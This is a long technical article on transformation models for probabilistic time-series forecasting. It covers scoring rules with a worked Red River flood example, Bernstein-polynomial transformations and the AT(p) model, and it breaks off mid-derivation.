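# Transformation models for probabilistic time-series forecasting, and how they compare with location-scale models

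## Forecasting a whole distribution: the background

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as the hourly demand for electricity in a city or the monthly return on a share index. A point forecast gives a single number for the next value, while a probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution, which shows how likely any range of values is. Classical probabilistic models use past data to set the centre and width of the distribution, but the modeller fixes its shape in advance. Transformation models estimate the shape from data as well. Rügamer, Baumann and colleagues (2021) adapted them to time series in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasts with Autoregressive Transformation Models*.

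### When one number is not enough

In the spring of 1997, Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, had to decide how high to raise their emergency levees against the Red River of the North. Since late February, federal forecasters had predicted a crest of 49 feet, assuming normal precipitation for the rest of the season. The river rose to 54.35 feet, according to *Forecasting Methodology*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's review of the flood. The agency's *Executive Summary* puts the damage around the two towns at $3.6 billion.

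The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* chapter reports that the river reached or passed the stated level in six of twelve such outlooks for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1997. But many users took the figure for a maximum. It was also only 0.2 foot above the 1979 record, which the city had survived, so people felt prepared.

But a levee built to the median crest fails in about half of such springs. The towns needed to know the height that the river had, say, a one per cent chance of passing, or the probability that it would top a levee of a given height. A distribution would have shown how uncertain the 49-foot forecast was, though it would not have made the river easier to predict, since a blizzard in early April and a poorly known relation between flow and water level caused much of the miss. The National Weather Service review recommended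 outlooks at several probabilities of exceedance. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, find the same need in hospital capacity planning, power grid balancing and financial risk management, which depends on the tails of a distribution more than on its average.

### Distribution functions, densities and quantiles

Let Y be the uncertain quantity. Its distribution function F gives the probability that Y comes out at or below a value y:

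F(y) = P(Y ≤ y).

F rises from 0 to 1 as y grows. If Y is the river's crest in feet, the chance that it passes 54 feet is 1 − F(54), a tail probability. Where F is smooth, its slope f(y) = F′(y) is the density, and the area under f between two points is the probability that Y lands between them. The height of f can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

A quantile runs the distribution function backwards. The α-quantile q_α = F⁻¹(α) is the value that Y stays at or below with probability α, so the median is the 0.5-quantile and the one-per-cent levee height is the 0.99-quantile. (This assumes that F is continuous and strictly increasing, so that exactly one such value exists.)

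Which quantile a decision calls for depends on what the two kinds of error cost. The textbook case is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders Q units before it knows the demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs c_u and each leftover unit costs c_o. One more unit on the order adds c_o if demand falls short of Q, which happens with probability F(Q), and saves c_u otherwise. The two effects balance where c_o F(Q) = c_u (1 − F(Q)), which gives the rule found in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012):

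Q = F⁻¹( c_u / (c_u + c_o) ).

If a missed sale costs a shop nine times as much as an unsold item, the shop should order the 0.9-quantile of demand. Ordering the expected demand is generally a mistake, as *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) points out, and a better estimate of the mean does not correct it.

The conditional distribution function F(y | x) = P(Y ≤ y | X = x) describes Y given that X = x. In time-series forecasting, x holds the past values, perhaps with covariates such as the temperature or the day of the week, and the conditional distribution of the next value is the predictive distribution. Point forecasts, intervals and quantiles are all summaries of it.

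### From a whole series to one step at a time

The joint density of a series y_1, …, y_T always splits into a chain: the density of the first value, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. The trouble is that the list of conditions grows with every step. A Markov assumption of order p cuts it short. Given the latest p values, it holds, older ones carry no further information about the next. The joint density then becomes

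f(y_1, …, y_T) = f(y_1, …, y_p) × ∏_{t=p+1}^{T} f(y_t | y_{t-1}, …, y_{t-p}).

With p = 1 and three observations, this is f(y_1) f(y_2 | y_1) f(y_3 | y_2). Rügamer and colleagues omit the first factor, which amounts to taking the first p values as given. This makes little difference in a long series.

The factorisation reduces describing a whole series to describing one conditional distribution, that of the next value given the last p. This distribution also determines forecasts further ahead. For p = 1, the density two steps ahead is the one-step density averaged over the values the series might take in between. The factorisation assumes that the next value depends on the past only through the last p values, so an hourly series with a weekly pattern needs either a very large p or covariates that encode the pattern.

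### Autoregressive and location-scale models

The simplest widely used choice for that conditional distribution is the Gaussian autoregressive model of order p, or AR(p):

Y_t = c + ρ_1 Y_{t-1} + … + ρ_p Y_{t-p} + σ ε_t,

where the errors ε_t are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Given the past, Y_t is normal with mean c + Σ ρ_j Y_{t-j} and standard deviation σ. Yesterday's value moves the centre of the forecast and nothing else: the bell curve is as wide after a turbulent week as after a quiet one.

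A location-scale model relaxes this. It has the form

Y_t = μ_t + σ_t ε_t,

in which the location μ_t and the scale σ_t > 0 may both depend on the past, while ε_t is independent of the past and always has the same distribution. Write F_ε for the distribution function of ε_t and f_ε for its density. The predictive distribution function is then F_ε((y − μ_t)/σ_t), the predictive density is f_ε((y − μ_t)/σ_t)/σ_t, and the α-quantile is μ_t plus σ_t times the α-quantile of ε_t. F_ε need not be normal. It can have heavy tails or lean to one side, but it has the same tails and the same lean at every time step, which limits what the model can represent.

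The standard way to let σ_t depend on the past comes from financial econometrics. Engle's ARCH model of 1982 (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, meaning a variance that changes with the past) ties today's variance to recent squared surprises, and Bollerslev's generalised version of 1986, GARCH, adds the previous variance:

σ_t² = ω + a (Y_{t-1} − μ_{t-1})² + b σ_{t-1}²,

with ω > 0 and a, b ≥ 0. Setting b = 0 gives back ARCH with one lag. Take ω = 0.05, a = 0.10 and b = 0.85, for which the long-run variance is 1. If the scale was 1 yesterday and the outcome missed its predicted centre by 4, today's variance is 0.05 + 1.60 + 0.85 = 2.5. With normal errors the 95% interval widens from ±1.96 to about ±3.10, and it narrows again slowly if calm returns. With b > 0 the scale draws on the whole history of the series, with fading weight, so that no finite Markov order describes the observations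 exactly.

Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz (2026), in *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series*, use the term "classical location-scale paradigm" for the pairing of (G)ARCH with an autoregressive moving-average model, which is like AR(p) but also uses past errors. Some extensions, which they trace back to Hansen (1994), also let skewness and tail weight change over time. These are not location-scale models in the sense used here, because the distribution of ε_t changes over time.

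### Judging a distribution by single outcomes

A forecaster issues a distribution F_t and then observes a single outcome y_t. Nobody observes the true distribution, so evaluating the forecasts requires many pairs of forecast and outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, state the aim of probabilistic forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. For example, 90% prediction intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions, and it depends only on the forecasts.

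The usual check of calibration is the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the predictive distribution function evaluated at the outcome:

u_t = F_t(y_t).

If F_t is continuous and correct, u_t is uniform between 0 and 1, because P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u. A histogram of many PIT values should therefore be flat. A U shape often means the forecasts are too narrow, since too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope suggests bias. For correct one-step forecasts, the PIT values are also independent over time, so correlation among them suggests the model has missed some of the dynamics.

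But a flat histogram is not enough to identify the better forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which they first drew a mean μ_t from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ_t and issued the correct distribution. Another ignored μ_t and always issued the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both produced flat histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes, respectively. Only the average width of those intervals distinguished the two, at 3.29 for the informed forecaster and 4.65 for the other.

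Scoring rules measure calibration and sharpness together in one number. The log score is the logarithm of the predictive density at the value that occurred,

log f_t(y_t),

and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the predictive distribution function with the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS(F_t, y_t) = ∫ (F_t(z) − 1{z ≥ y_t})² dz,

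where 1{z ≥ y_t} equals 1 if z ≥ y_t and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The CRPS has the same unit as the data, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error. Signs differ across the literature: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat both scores as rewards, whereas Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat both as penalties. In the simulation just described the informed forecaster averaged a log score of −1.41 against −1.75, and a CRPS of 0.56 against 0.78.

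Both scores are strictly proper, so a forecaster who believes in a distribution gets the best expected score by stating exactly that distribution. Some plausible scoring rules lack this property. Suppose the score were the density itself, without the logarithm, and the true distribution were standard normal. An honest forecast would then score 0.28 on average. A uniform forecast between −0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.38, even though the outcome falls outside that range more than six times in ten. With the logarithm, the uniform forecast's expected score is minus infinity, because it assigns zero density to those outcomes.

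For a worked example, go back to the river and imagine two forecasts of the crest, both normal and both centred on 49 feet. Forecast A has a standard deviation of 1 foot and forecast B one of 3 feet. For a normal forecast with z = (y − μ)/σ, the log score is −½ log(2π) − log σ − z²/2. Gneiting and Raftery also give a closed form for the CRPS, which with the sign used here reads

CRPS = σ [ z (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

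where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The crest of 54.35 feet lies 5.35 standard deviations above the centre of A and 1.78 above that of B. The log score of A is −0.92 − 0 − 14.31 = −15.23, and that of B is −0.92 − 1.10 − 1.59 = −3.61. The table adds the CRPS and, for contrast, a milder spring that crests at 49.5 feet.

| Forecast | Log score at 54.35 ft | CRPS at 54.35 ft | Log score at 49.5 ft | CRPS at 49.5 ft |
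|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: σ = 1 ft | −15.23 | 4.79 ft | −1.04 | 0.33 ft |
| B: σ = 3 ft | −3.61 | 3.75 ft | −2.03 | 0.73 ft |

B does better on both scores in the flood year and A does better on both in the mild one, so a single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast is better. The PIT values for the flood are 0.96 under B and almost 1 under A. For the levee, the gap between the two forecasts' probabilities that the river will pass 54 feet matters more than any score. That probability is about 1 in 21 under B and less than one in a million under A.

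The two scores also weigh the same miss differently. Suppose the flood comes in one spring out of six and the mild crest in the other five. B then has the better average log score (−2.29 against −3.41), but A has the better average CRPS (1.07 feet against 1.24). Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the log score heavily penalises a very low density at the outcome, however close the rest of the forecast lies, whereas the CRPS rewards probability placed nearby. Strict propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average, so two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Anyone comparing models should therefore state which score they use.

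Neither A nor B can describe a river with two typical kinds of spring, one with a late blizzard and one without, because both are bell curves and changing μ or σ only yields another bell curve. According to Rügamer and colleagues, a fixed parametric form helps to guard against overfitting, which means mistaking the accidents of a limited sample for structure, but it may also limit what the model can express. What does a forecaster gain and give up by estimating the shape of the distribution through a transformation instead of fixing it in advance?

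## How an increasing function turns a simple error distribution into a flexible one

A transformation model keeps the error distribution simple and estimates the function that connects it to the data. The idea applies even to a single continuous outcome Y, such as the peak water level of a river, with an unknown distribution function F_Y. The modeller chooses a base distribution F_Z in advance, such as the standard normal, and assumes that a strictly increasing transformation function h turns Y into a variable Z = h(Y) with distribution F_Z, so estimating F_Y means estimating h.

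### From the base distribution to the outcome

Since h is increasing, Y ≤ y happens exactly when h(Y) ≤ h(y). Therefore

F_Y(y) = P(h(Y) ≤ h(y)) = F_Z(h(y)).

The α-quantile of Y is h⁻¹(F_Z⁻¹(α)), and drawing Z from F_Z and solving h(Y) = Z for Y simulates an outcome. If F_Z is standard normal and h is the straight line h(y) = (y − μ)/σ, then Y is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, whereas a nonlinear h makes Y non-normal.

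Does a suitable h always exist? Suppose that F_Y is continuous and strictly increasing. Then F_Y(Y) is uniform between 0 and 1, which is the fact behind the PIT histogram, and F_Z⁻¹ turns a uniform variable into one with distribution F_Z. So the function

h = F_Z⁻¹ ∘ F_Y

does the job. It is also the only one that does: applying F_Z⁻¹ to both sides of F_Y(y) = F_Z(h(y)) leaves no other choice. Hothorn, Möst and Bühlmann (2015), in *Most Likely Transformations*, give this argument and extend it to discrete outcomes, for which h is a step function. Writing the model in terms of h therefore excludes no distribution. Restrictions come in only when the modeller limits the form of h.

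F_Z has to meet only a few mild conditions. It must have no unknown parameters, and its density must be positive on the whole real line, log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards, which helps estimation) and smooth, with two bounded derivatives. The usual choices are the standard normal, the standard logistic and the minimum extreme value distribution, F_Z(z) = 1 − exp(−exp(z)). A free mean or standard deviation in F_Z would be redundant, because h can already shift and stretch the outcome.

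Differentiating F_Z(h(y)) with the chain rule gives the density:

f_Y(y) = f_Z(h(y)) h′(y).

The probability density of an outcome is the base density at its transformed value z, multiplied by the slope of h. Where h is steep, a short range of outcomes maps to a long range of z and so has a lot of probability. Few outcomes fall where h is nearly flat. To model a river with two typical kinds of spring, h must therefore rise steeply, level off and rise steeply again.

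### From one parameter to a whole function

In 1964 George Box and David Cox proposed transforming a positive outcome by a power before fitting a regression with normal errors:

h_λ(y) = (y^λ − 1)/λ for λ ≠ 0, and h_0(y) = log y.

The analyst estimates λ from the data. At λ = 1 the outcome's distribution keeps its shape, and at λ = 0 the model is log-normal. A single parameter can correct skew, but it cannot fit a distribution of arbitrary shape. In general, the transformed outcome cannot even be exactly normal, because it is bounded on one side. With λ = ½, for example, it never falls below −2.

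Cox's 1972 regression model for survival analysis, the study of the time until an event, goes to the other extreme and leaves h completely unspecified. Its users have mostly wanted the covariate effects and treated h as a nuisance. Hothorn, Kneib and Bühlmann (2013), in *Conditional transformation models*, instead estimated h itself and let its shape depend on covariates, fitting it by minimising scores such as the CRPS. *Most Likely Transformations* (journal version 2018) then wrote h as a weighted sum of known functions, which made it possible to fit the whole class by ordinary maximum likelihood.

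Baumann, Hothorn and Rügamer (2020), in *Deep Conditional Transformation Models*, modeled the covariate effects with neural networks. Wang, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression via Deep Conditional Transformation Models*, used these models to rank parents and children within groups of similar background, since a person's rank in such a group is the conditional distribution function evaluated at that person's outcome.

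### Bernstein polynomials

The known functions are usually Bernstein polynomials. Choose an interval [l, u] for the outcome and rescale it to ỹ = (y − l)/(u − l), which runs from 0 to 1. The basis of order M consists of the M + 1 functions

b_{m,M}(ỹ) = C(M, m) ỹ^m (1 − ỹ)^{M−m}, for m = 0, …, M,

where C(M, m) is the binomial coefficient. (Many papers write the same functions as Beta densities divided by M + 1.) The transformation function is then

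h(y) = Σ_m ϑ_m b_{m,M}(ỹ).

The basis functions are never negative and add up to 1 at every point, so h(y) is a weighted average of the coefficients. The weight on ϑ_m is largest at ỹ = m/M. At each end of the interval, one coefficient has all the weight, so h(l) = ϑ_0 and h(u) = ϑ_M.

The derivative is again a Bernstein polynomial, one order lower, and its coefficients are the steps between neighbouring ϑ's:

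h′(y) = M/(u − l) × Σ_{m=0}^{M−1} (ϑ_{m+1} − ϑ_m) b_{m,M−1}(ỹ).

If ϑ_0 < ϑ_1 < … < ϑ_M, every step is positive and h increases across the whole interval, so M inequalities replace a condition on infinitely many points. Software can enforce them by starting from ϑ_0 and adding positive increments.

This example on [0, 1] uses M = 3, ϑ = (−3, −0.2, 0.2, 3) and a standard normal base. The weighted average at y = 0.25 is as follows.

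| m | ϑ_m | Weight b_{m,3}(0.25) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.4219 | −1.2656 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4219 | −0.0844 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1406 | 0.0281 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0469 |
| Sum | | 1 | −1.275 |

So h(0.25) = −1.275, and the probability of an outcome at or below 0.25 is Φ(−1.275) ≈ 0.101. The steps between the coefficients are 2.8, 0.4 and 2.8, which gives the slope

h′(0.25) = 3 × (2.8 × 0.5625 + 0.4 × 0.375 + 2.8 × 0.0625) = 5.7.

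The base density at −1.275 is about 0.177, and multiplying it by 5.7 gives a density of about 1.009.

By comparison, the evenly spaced coefficients (−3, −1, 1, 3) give the straight line h(y) = 6y − 3, so Y is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/6. Its density is 2.39 at the centre and 0.78 at y = 0.25. Moving the two inner coefficients towards zero lowers the density at the centre to 1.91 and shifts probability towards the shoulders.

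A density with two peaks needs an h that is flatter in the middle. With M = 6 and ϑ = (−3, −1, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 1, 3), the density is 1.35 at y = 0.25 and y = 0.75 but only 1.20 at y = 0.5. This h is still a cubic. Written with M = 3, its coefficients are (−3, 1, −1, 3), which are not in increasing order even though h increases everywhere. Ordered coefficients are therefore sufficient for an increasing h, but not necessary, and requiring them at a low order excludes some valid transformations that a higher order allows.

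Requiring the coefficients to be in increasing order does not limit which increasing, continuous functions the polynomial can approximate as its degree M grows. If the coefficients are the target function's values at the points m/M, they are automatically in order, and the polynomial converges uniformly to the target as M increases. Bernstein devised this construction to prove that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. The size of the error depends on the degree, as *Robust normalizing flows using Bernstein-type polynomials* (2021) explains for a related class of machine-learning models.

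With a normal base, M = 1 allows only normal distributions. At the other extreme, M is one less than the number of observations. Hothorn and colleagues argue in *Most Likely Transformations* that the fit then reproduces the empirical distribution function, which jumps by the same amount at each observation and converges to the true distribution function. They conclude that without covariates one cannot choose M "too large", because the monotonicity constraint already restrains the curve. But their argument concerns the distribution function, and a density that follows single observations too closely would still do badly on the log score.

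In their data example, nine coefficients (M = 8) reproduced the two-peaked density of waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, and M = 40 gave almost identical distribution functions. According to Rügamer and colleagues, M is usually far below 50. But Arpogaus, Kneib and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Bernstein Normalizing Flows for Flexible Multivariate Density Regression with Interpretable Marginals*, needed high orders for some data sets. They suspect the cause is the basis's fixed, even spacing, which cannot provide more detail where it is needed, and they consider splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces) better suited to abrupt changes.

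### Beyond the ends of the interval

In the worked example, h runs from −3 to 3, and a standard normal variable falls below −3 with probability 0.00135. The polynomial covers 99.73% of the probability, leaving 0.00135 beyond each end. No finite coefficients can bring this remainder to zero, so the model needs a rule for h outside [l, u] to make F_Y a complete distribution function.

The remainder is small, but it can contain the outcomes that matter most. If a model for the Red River had ended its interval at the record crest of 1979, the 1997 flood would have crested more than five feet above the interval, and the extrapolation rule alone would have determined the probability predicted for that flood.

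An earlier neural-network version avoided the problem by squeezing every outcome into the interval with an S-shaped function. Arpogaus, Voss and colleagues (2022), in *Short-Term Density Forecasting of Low-Voltage Load using Bernstein-Polynomial Normalizing Flows*, found that this made the inverse of h numerically unstable. The instability mattered because a high-order Bernstein polynomial has no closed-form inverse, so simulation depends on a root-finding routine. The paper instead extends h beyond the interval as a straight line. It also forces ϑ_0 to be at most −3 and ϑ_M at least 3, so that for a normal base no more than 0.27% of the probability can lie outside the interval.

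In the example, the slope at the lower end is 3 × 2.8 = 8.4, so linear extension gives h(y) = −3 + 8.4y for y < 0. Below zero, Y then has the tail of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/8.4, or about 0.12, and the density is continuous at zero. The drawback of linear extension is that the tail's width depends on ϑ_1 − ϑ_0, and the few observations near the lower end largely determine that difference.

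A spline with identity tails fixes the shape of the distribution's tails in advance. Brachem and Kneib (2026), in *Reconciling Interpretability with Covariate-Dependent Shape Flexibility in Penalized Transformation Models*, use an increasing cubic spline on a core interval [a, b] and set h(r) = r outside it, where r is the outcome on a standardised scale. They fix seven of the spline's coefficients so that it joins the line h(r) = r smoothly at both ends. The transformation can then redistribute probability only within the core. Before a final restandardisation, the distribution of r outside the core is F_Z. By default the core runs from −4 to 4, which covers about 99.994% of a standard normal distribution. Widening the core without adding coefficients makes the spline coarser.

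On the scale r = 6y − 3, the interval in the worked example becomes [−3, 3], and both rules assign a probability of 0.00135 to outcomes below y = 0. For outcomes below y = −0.1, linear extension gives Φ(−3.84), about 0.00006, and an identity tail gives Φ(−3.6), about 0.00016. The second probability is more than two and a half times the first because the rules use different conventions for a region without data.

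All of these rules make h a straight line outside the core, so Y keeps the type of tail that F_Z has. If F_Z is normal, the tails of Y always decay as fast as those of some normal distribution. Brachem and Kneib point out that such a model cannot learn polynomial tails, which decay far more slowly. They suggest using a quantile–quantile plot of the transformed residuals to check whether the core ends too early. Outcomes with heavy tails therefore need a suitable F_Z, however flexible h is within the core.

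### Two ways for covariates to enter

The existence argument holds separately for each value x of the covariates, so a function h(· | x) with

P(Y ≤ y | x) = F_Z(h(y | x))

always exists. This is the conditional transformation model. Baumann and colleagues write it as

h(y | x) = Σ_m ϑ_m(x) b_{m,M}(ỹ) + β(x),

which offers two routes for a covariate: through β(x) it shifts h up or down, and through ϑ(x) it changes the shape of h.

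In a shift transformation model, the coefficients ϑ stay constant and only β(x) varies with x. A positive β(x) raises the distribution function everywhere, which moves probability towards smaller outcomes. The α-quantile is h⁻¹(F_Z⁻¹(α) − β(x)). Some papers use h(y) − m(x) instead of h(y) + β(x), which reverses the sign.

An additive shift can change the higher moments of Y, such as variance and skewness, even though it leaves those of the transformed outcome h(Y) unchanged. Hothorn, Kneib and Bühlmann wrote that the higher moments cannot depend on the covariates under such a shift, which is right for h(Y). Baumann and colleagues seem to contradict this when they write that the higher moments do depend on the covariates as soon as h is nonlinear, but their statement is right for Y. In the worked example with M = 3, a shift of β = 1 moves the median from 0.50 to 0.30. It also narrows the interquartile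 range from 0.276 to 0.250 and makes it lopsided, with 0.117 below the median and 0.133 above.

But all these changes depend on a single number, β(x). When two conditional distribution functions from a shift model have different values of β(x), the one with the larger value lies above the other at every y, so they never cross. The model therefore cannot represent a covariate that widens the distribution without moving the median.

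Letting ϑ depend on x removes this restriction. Take a covariate x between 0 and 1 and M = 6, and set

ϑ(x) = (1 − x)(−3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3) + x(−3, −1, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 1, 3).

At x = 0 this is the normal distribution with standard deviation 1/6, and at x = 1 it is the earlier two-peaked distribution. The median stays at 0.5 throughout. For every x in between, the coefficients stay in increasing order, because a weighted average of two increasing sequences is increasing. Baumann and colleagues similarly keep the coefficients in order by combining increasing columns of coefficients with covariate terms that are never negative.

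Hothorn, Möst and Bühlmann modelled the duration of Old Faithful's eruptions given the waiting time, with coefficients that vary smoothly with the wait. In the estimated distribution, eruptions are long after short waits and form two clusters, short and long, after waits of more than 70 minutes. The model describes this pattern without having to shift one fixed curve, and a regression for the mean would have missed it.

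The price is the number of coefficients. A linear effect through β(x) takes one, and the same effect through ϑ(x) takes M + 1. For two groups A and B, *Most Likely Transformations* describes a way to see whether the extra ones earn their keep: estimate h(y | B) − h(y | A) as a function of y, with a confidence band. If the difference could plausibly be constant, a shift is enough. (A covariate can also multiply h(y), which rescales it.)

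### Linear regression and the Cox model as special cases

For linear regression, choose the normal base and a straight line:

h(y | x) = (y − α − xᵀγ)/σ.

Setting this equal to Z and solving for the outcome gives Y = α + xᵀγ + σZ. In the general notation, the slope of h is 1/σ and the shift is −xᵀγ/σ, so the shift measures covariate effects in units of the error's standard deviation. *Estimating Conditional Distributions with Neural Networks using R package deeptrafo* (2022) notes that with another base distribution, the same linear h gives a regression with errors from F_Z.

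The Cox model needs the extreme value base and an arbitrary increasing h. The probability that the event has not happened by time y is then

1 − F_Z(h(y) + β(x)) = exp(−exp(h(y)) × exp(β(x))).

The function Λ(y) = exp(h(y)) is the cumulative hazard when β(x) = 0. Its slope is the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among those who have not yet experienced it. Covariates multiply the hazard by the same factor, exp(β(x)), at every time, which is the proportional-hazards assumption that defines Cox's model. Cox's method estimates the covariate effects without specifying Λ. Using a Bernstein polynomial for h = log Λ gives what *Deep conditional transformation models for survival analysis* (2022) calls a parametric version of the Cox model. If h is linear in log y, the model is the Weibull model, a standard parametric choice for survival times.

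With the logistic base, β(x) is instead an additive change in the log-odds of Y ≤ y, so the odds change by the same factor at every y. This is the proportional odds model.

### When the choice of F_Z matters

Without covariates, the choice of F_Z is a convention. Suppose Y has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that F_Y(y) = 1 − exp(−y). The extreme value base reproduces this distribution with h(y) = log y, and the normal base does so with h(y) = Φ⁻¹(1 − exp(−y)). Both combinations give Y the same distribution, so data cannot favour one base over the other.

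F_Z can be chosen freely only if h is flexible enough to make up for the choice. Baumann and colleagues call F_Z decisive when M is small. With linear extrapolation, F_Z also determines the type of tail, however large M is.

Now add a shift. Under the extreme value base, β = log 2 ≈ 0.693 doubles the hazard, and the distribution function becomes 1 − exp(−2y). Under the normal base, a shift of 0.764 gives the same probability at y = 1. Elsewhere the two models part ways:

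| y | P(Y ≤ y), no shift | Shift with extreme value base | Shift with normal base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.181 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Both models start from the same distribution and have the same effect at y = 1, but they give clearly different probabilities of a very early event. Changing h cannot remove this difference, because the unshifted distribution determines h for each base distribution. A shift model assumes that F_Z⁻¹(F(y | x)) differs between any two covariate values by the same amount at every y. Whether this assumption holds depends on F_Z, and it can be tested against data.

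If ϑ(x) can reshape h freely at every x, the choice of F_Z again matters little. Hothorn, Möst and Bühlmann make this point about their geyser model, provided that h is flexible enough to compensate. But with several covariates, modellers usually add the separate effects on h, and effects that are additive under one F_Z may not be additive under another. An autoregressive model in which past values shift h also relies on effects being additive under its F_Z, so that choice is an assumption to test against the data.

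## Adding past values: the AT(p) model and its relation to AR models

A transformation model becomes a time-series model once its covariates include past values. An autoregressive transformation model, or ATM, is any conditional transformation model of this kind:

P(Y_t ≤ y | Y_{t-1}, …, Y_{t-p}, x) = F_Z(h_t(y | Y_{t-1}, …, Y_{t-p}, x)).

The subscript on h_t allows the transformation to change over time. This definition alone excludes almost nothing, since a suitable h_t exists for every possible history. Rügamer and colleagues narrow it by assuming that the past values, or lags, pass through the same transformation as the outcome.

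### One transformation for the outcome and its lags

Under this assumption the model becomes

h(Y_t | x) = g(h(Y_{t-1} | x), …, h(Y_{t-p} | x); x) + Z_t,

where the Z_t are independent draws from F_Z. The function h carries all p + 1 values to the transformed scale, and g makes the prediction there. It is a regression with additive errors, except that the data also determine the scale on which the errors are additive. The lag function g can be nonlinear, for instance a neural network, and it need not be increasing. Only h has to be.

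The AT(p) model applies the same transformation to the lags as to the outcome. Rügamer and colleagues argue that autoregression, the regression of a series on its own past, makes sense only if past and present are on the same scale. *Estimating Conditional Distributions with Neural Networks using R package deeptrafo* adds a practical reason for ordinal series, such as monthly ratings on a five-point scale. Each raw lag would need four indicator variables, whereas a transformed lag is a single number.

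The alternative is to leave the lags untransformed, which can give very bad forecasts when h is curved. For example, let h(y) = 2 log y with a normal base. With a transformed lag and a coefficient of 0.6, the median forecast after a value y is y^0.6. This is 2.30 after a 4 and 6.03 after a 20, so the model returns towards its usual level after a high value. With a raw lag, 2 log Y_t = γY_{t-1} + Z_t, the median is exp(γy/2). Setting γ = 0.416 gives the same median of 2.30 after a 4, but the median after a 20 is 64, and the model explodes.

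The choice between transformed and raw lags may matter less on well-behaved data. The deeptrafo paper compared them on monthly mean maximum temperatures in Melbourne from 1971 to 1990, with three lags, a shift for each calendar month, a logistic base and M = 6. Over the twelve months from June 1977, the log-likelihood was −22.5 with transformed lags and −20.1 with raw lags, so the raw lags fitted slightly better. The paper still favours transformed lags because of their autoregressive structure. But the comparison is in-sample and covers only twelve observations, so it is weak evidence of which model forecasts better.

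A third model in that comparison, which also let the lags change the shape of h, reached −19.5. The structural assumption rules out such models. Rügamer and colleagues exclude them because they argue that these models would describe the joint distribution of the present and the whole past, contrary to the Markov assumption. This is true if the shape of each lag's transformation depends on that lag's own past, because the transformation of Y_{t-1} then depends on Y_{t-p-1}, and so on backwards. But a shape that depends only on the latest p values is compatible with a Markov model of order p.

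### The linear case

The AT(p) model is the ATM with a linear lag function:

h(Y_t) = ρ_1 h(Y_{t-1}) + … + ρ_p h(Y_{t-p}) + Z_t.

The coefficients have the usual AR sign, so a positive ρ_j means a high value j steps ago raises the forecast. Rügamer and colleagues put the lag terms on the same side of the equation as h(Y_t), which makes their coefficients φ_j equal to −ρ_j.

The prediction on the transformed scale is m = Σ ρ_j h(y_{t-j}). The predictive distribution function is then F_Z(h(y) − m), the density is f_Z(h(y) − m) h′(y), and the α-quantile is h⁻¹(m + F_Z⁻¹(α)). The AT(p) model is thus a shift transformation model in which past values affect the predictive distribution only through the single number m.

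Covariates can enter by the same two routes as in any conditional transformation model:

P(Y_t ≤ y | past, x) = F_Z(h(y | x) − Σ ρ_j h(y_{t-j} | x) + r(x)).

The term r(x) is a shift like β(x), so a positive value lowers the forecast. A seasonal effect that only moves the series up and down on the transformed scale belongs in r(x), as a set of month indicators or a smooth cyclic function of time. A seasonal lag among the autoregressive terms, such as Y_{t-12} in monthly data, can also capture this effect. If the season also changes the shape of the distribution, the coefficients ϑ of the Bernstein polynomial have to depend on it. Rügamer and colleagues illustrate both cases with an imaginary interest rate that is autoregressive on the log scale, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2. The year rescales the logarithm through ϑ, and the month adds a cyclic shift through r.

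A shift also affects later values through the lags. In the model with h(y) = 2 log y and ρ = 0.6, suppose a new policy permanently sets r to −0.5. If the series was at its median of 1, the median of the next value rises to 1.28. That value feeds into the one after it, and the long-run median rises to 1.87. On the transformed scale, the long-run effect is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the immediate one, as in an ordinary AR model.

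When ϑ depends on the season, the equation above and the general form that Rügamer and colleagues give both apply the current month's transformation to the lags. This can distort the forecast. For example, if h standardises temperatures by month, and December averages 5°C and January 2°C, an ordinary December is treated as a warm January and pushes the January forecast up. Month indicators in r(x) can cancel this constant error, but they cannot correct for a difference in spread between the two months. Transforming every value with its own month's h avoids the problem and also makes it easier to forecast further ahead.

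### A straight line gives the AR model

With M = 1 the Bernstein polynomial is the straight line from ϑ_0 at l to ϑ_1 at u. Extending it linearly beyond the interval gives the same line everywhere:

h(y) = a + by, with b = (ϑ_1 − ϑ_0)/(u − l) > 0 and a = ϑ_0 − bl.

Substitute this into the AT(p) equation without covariates:

a + bY_t = Σ ρ_j (a + bY_{t-j}) + Z_t.

Subtracting a and dividing by b gives

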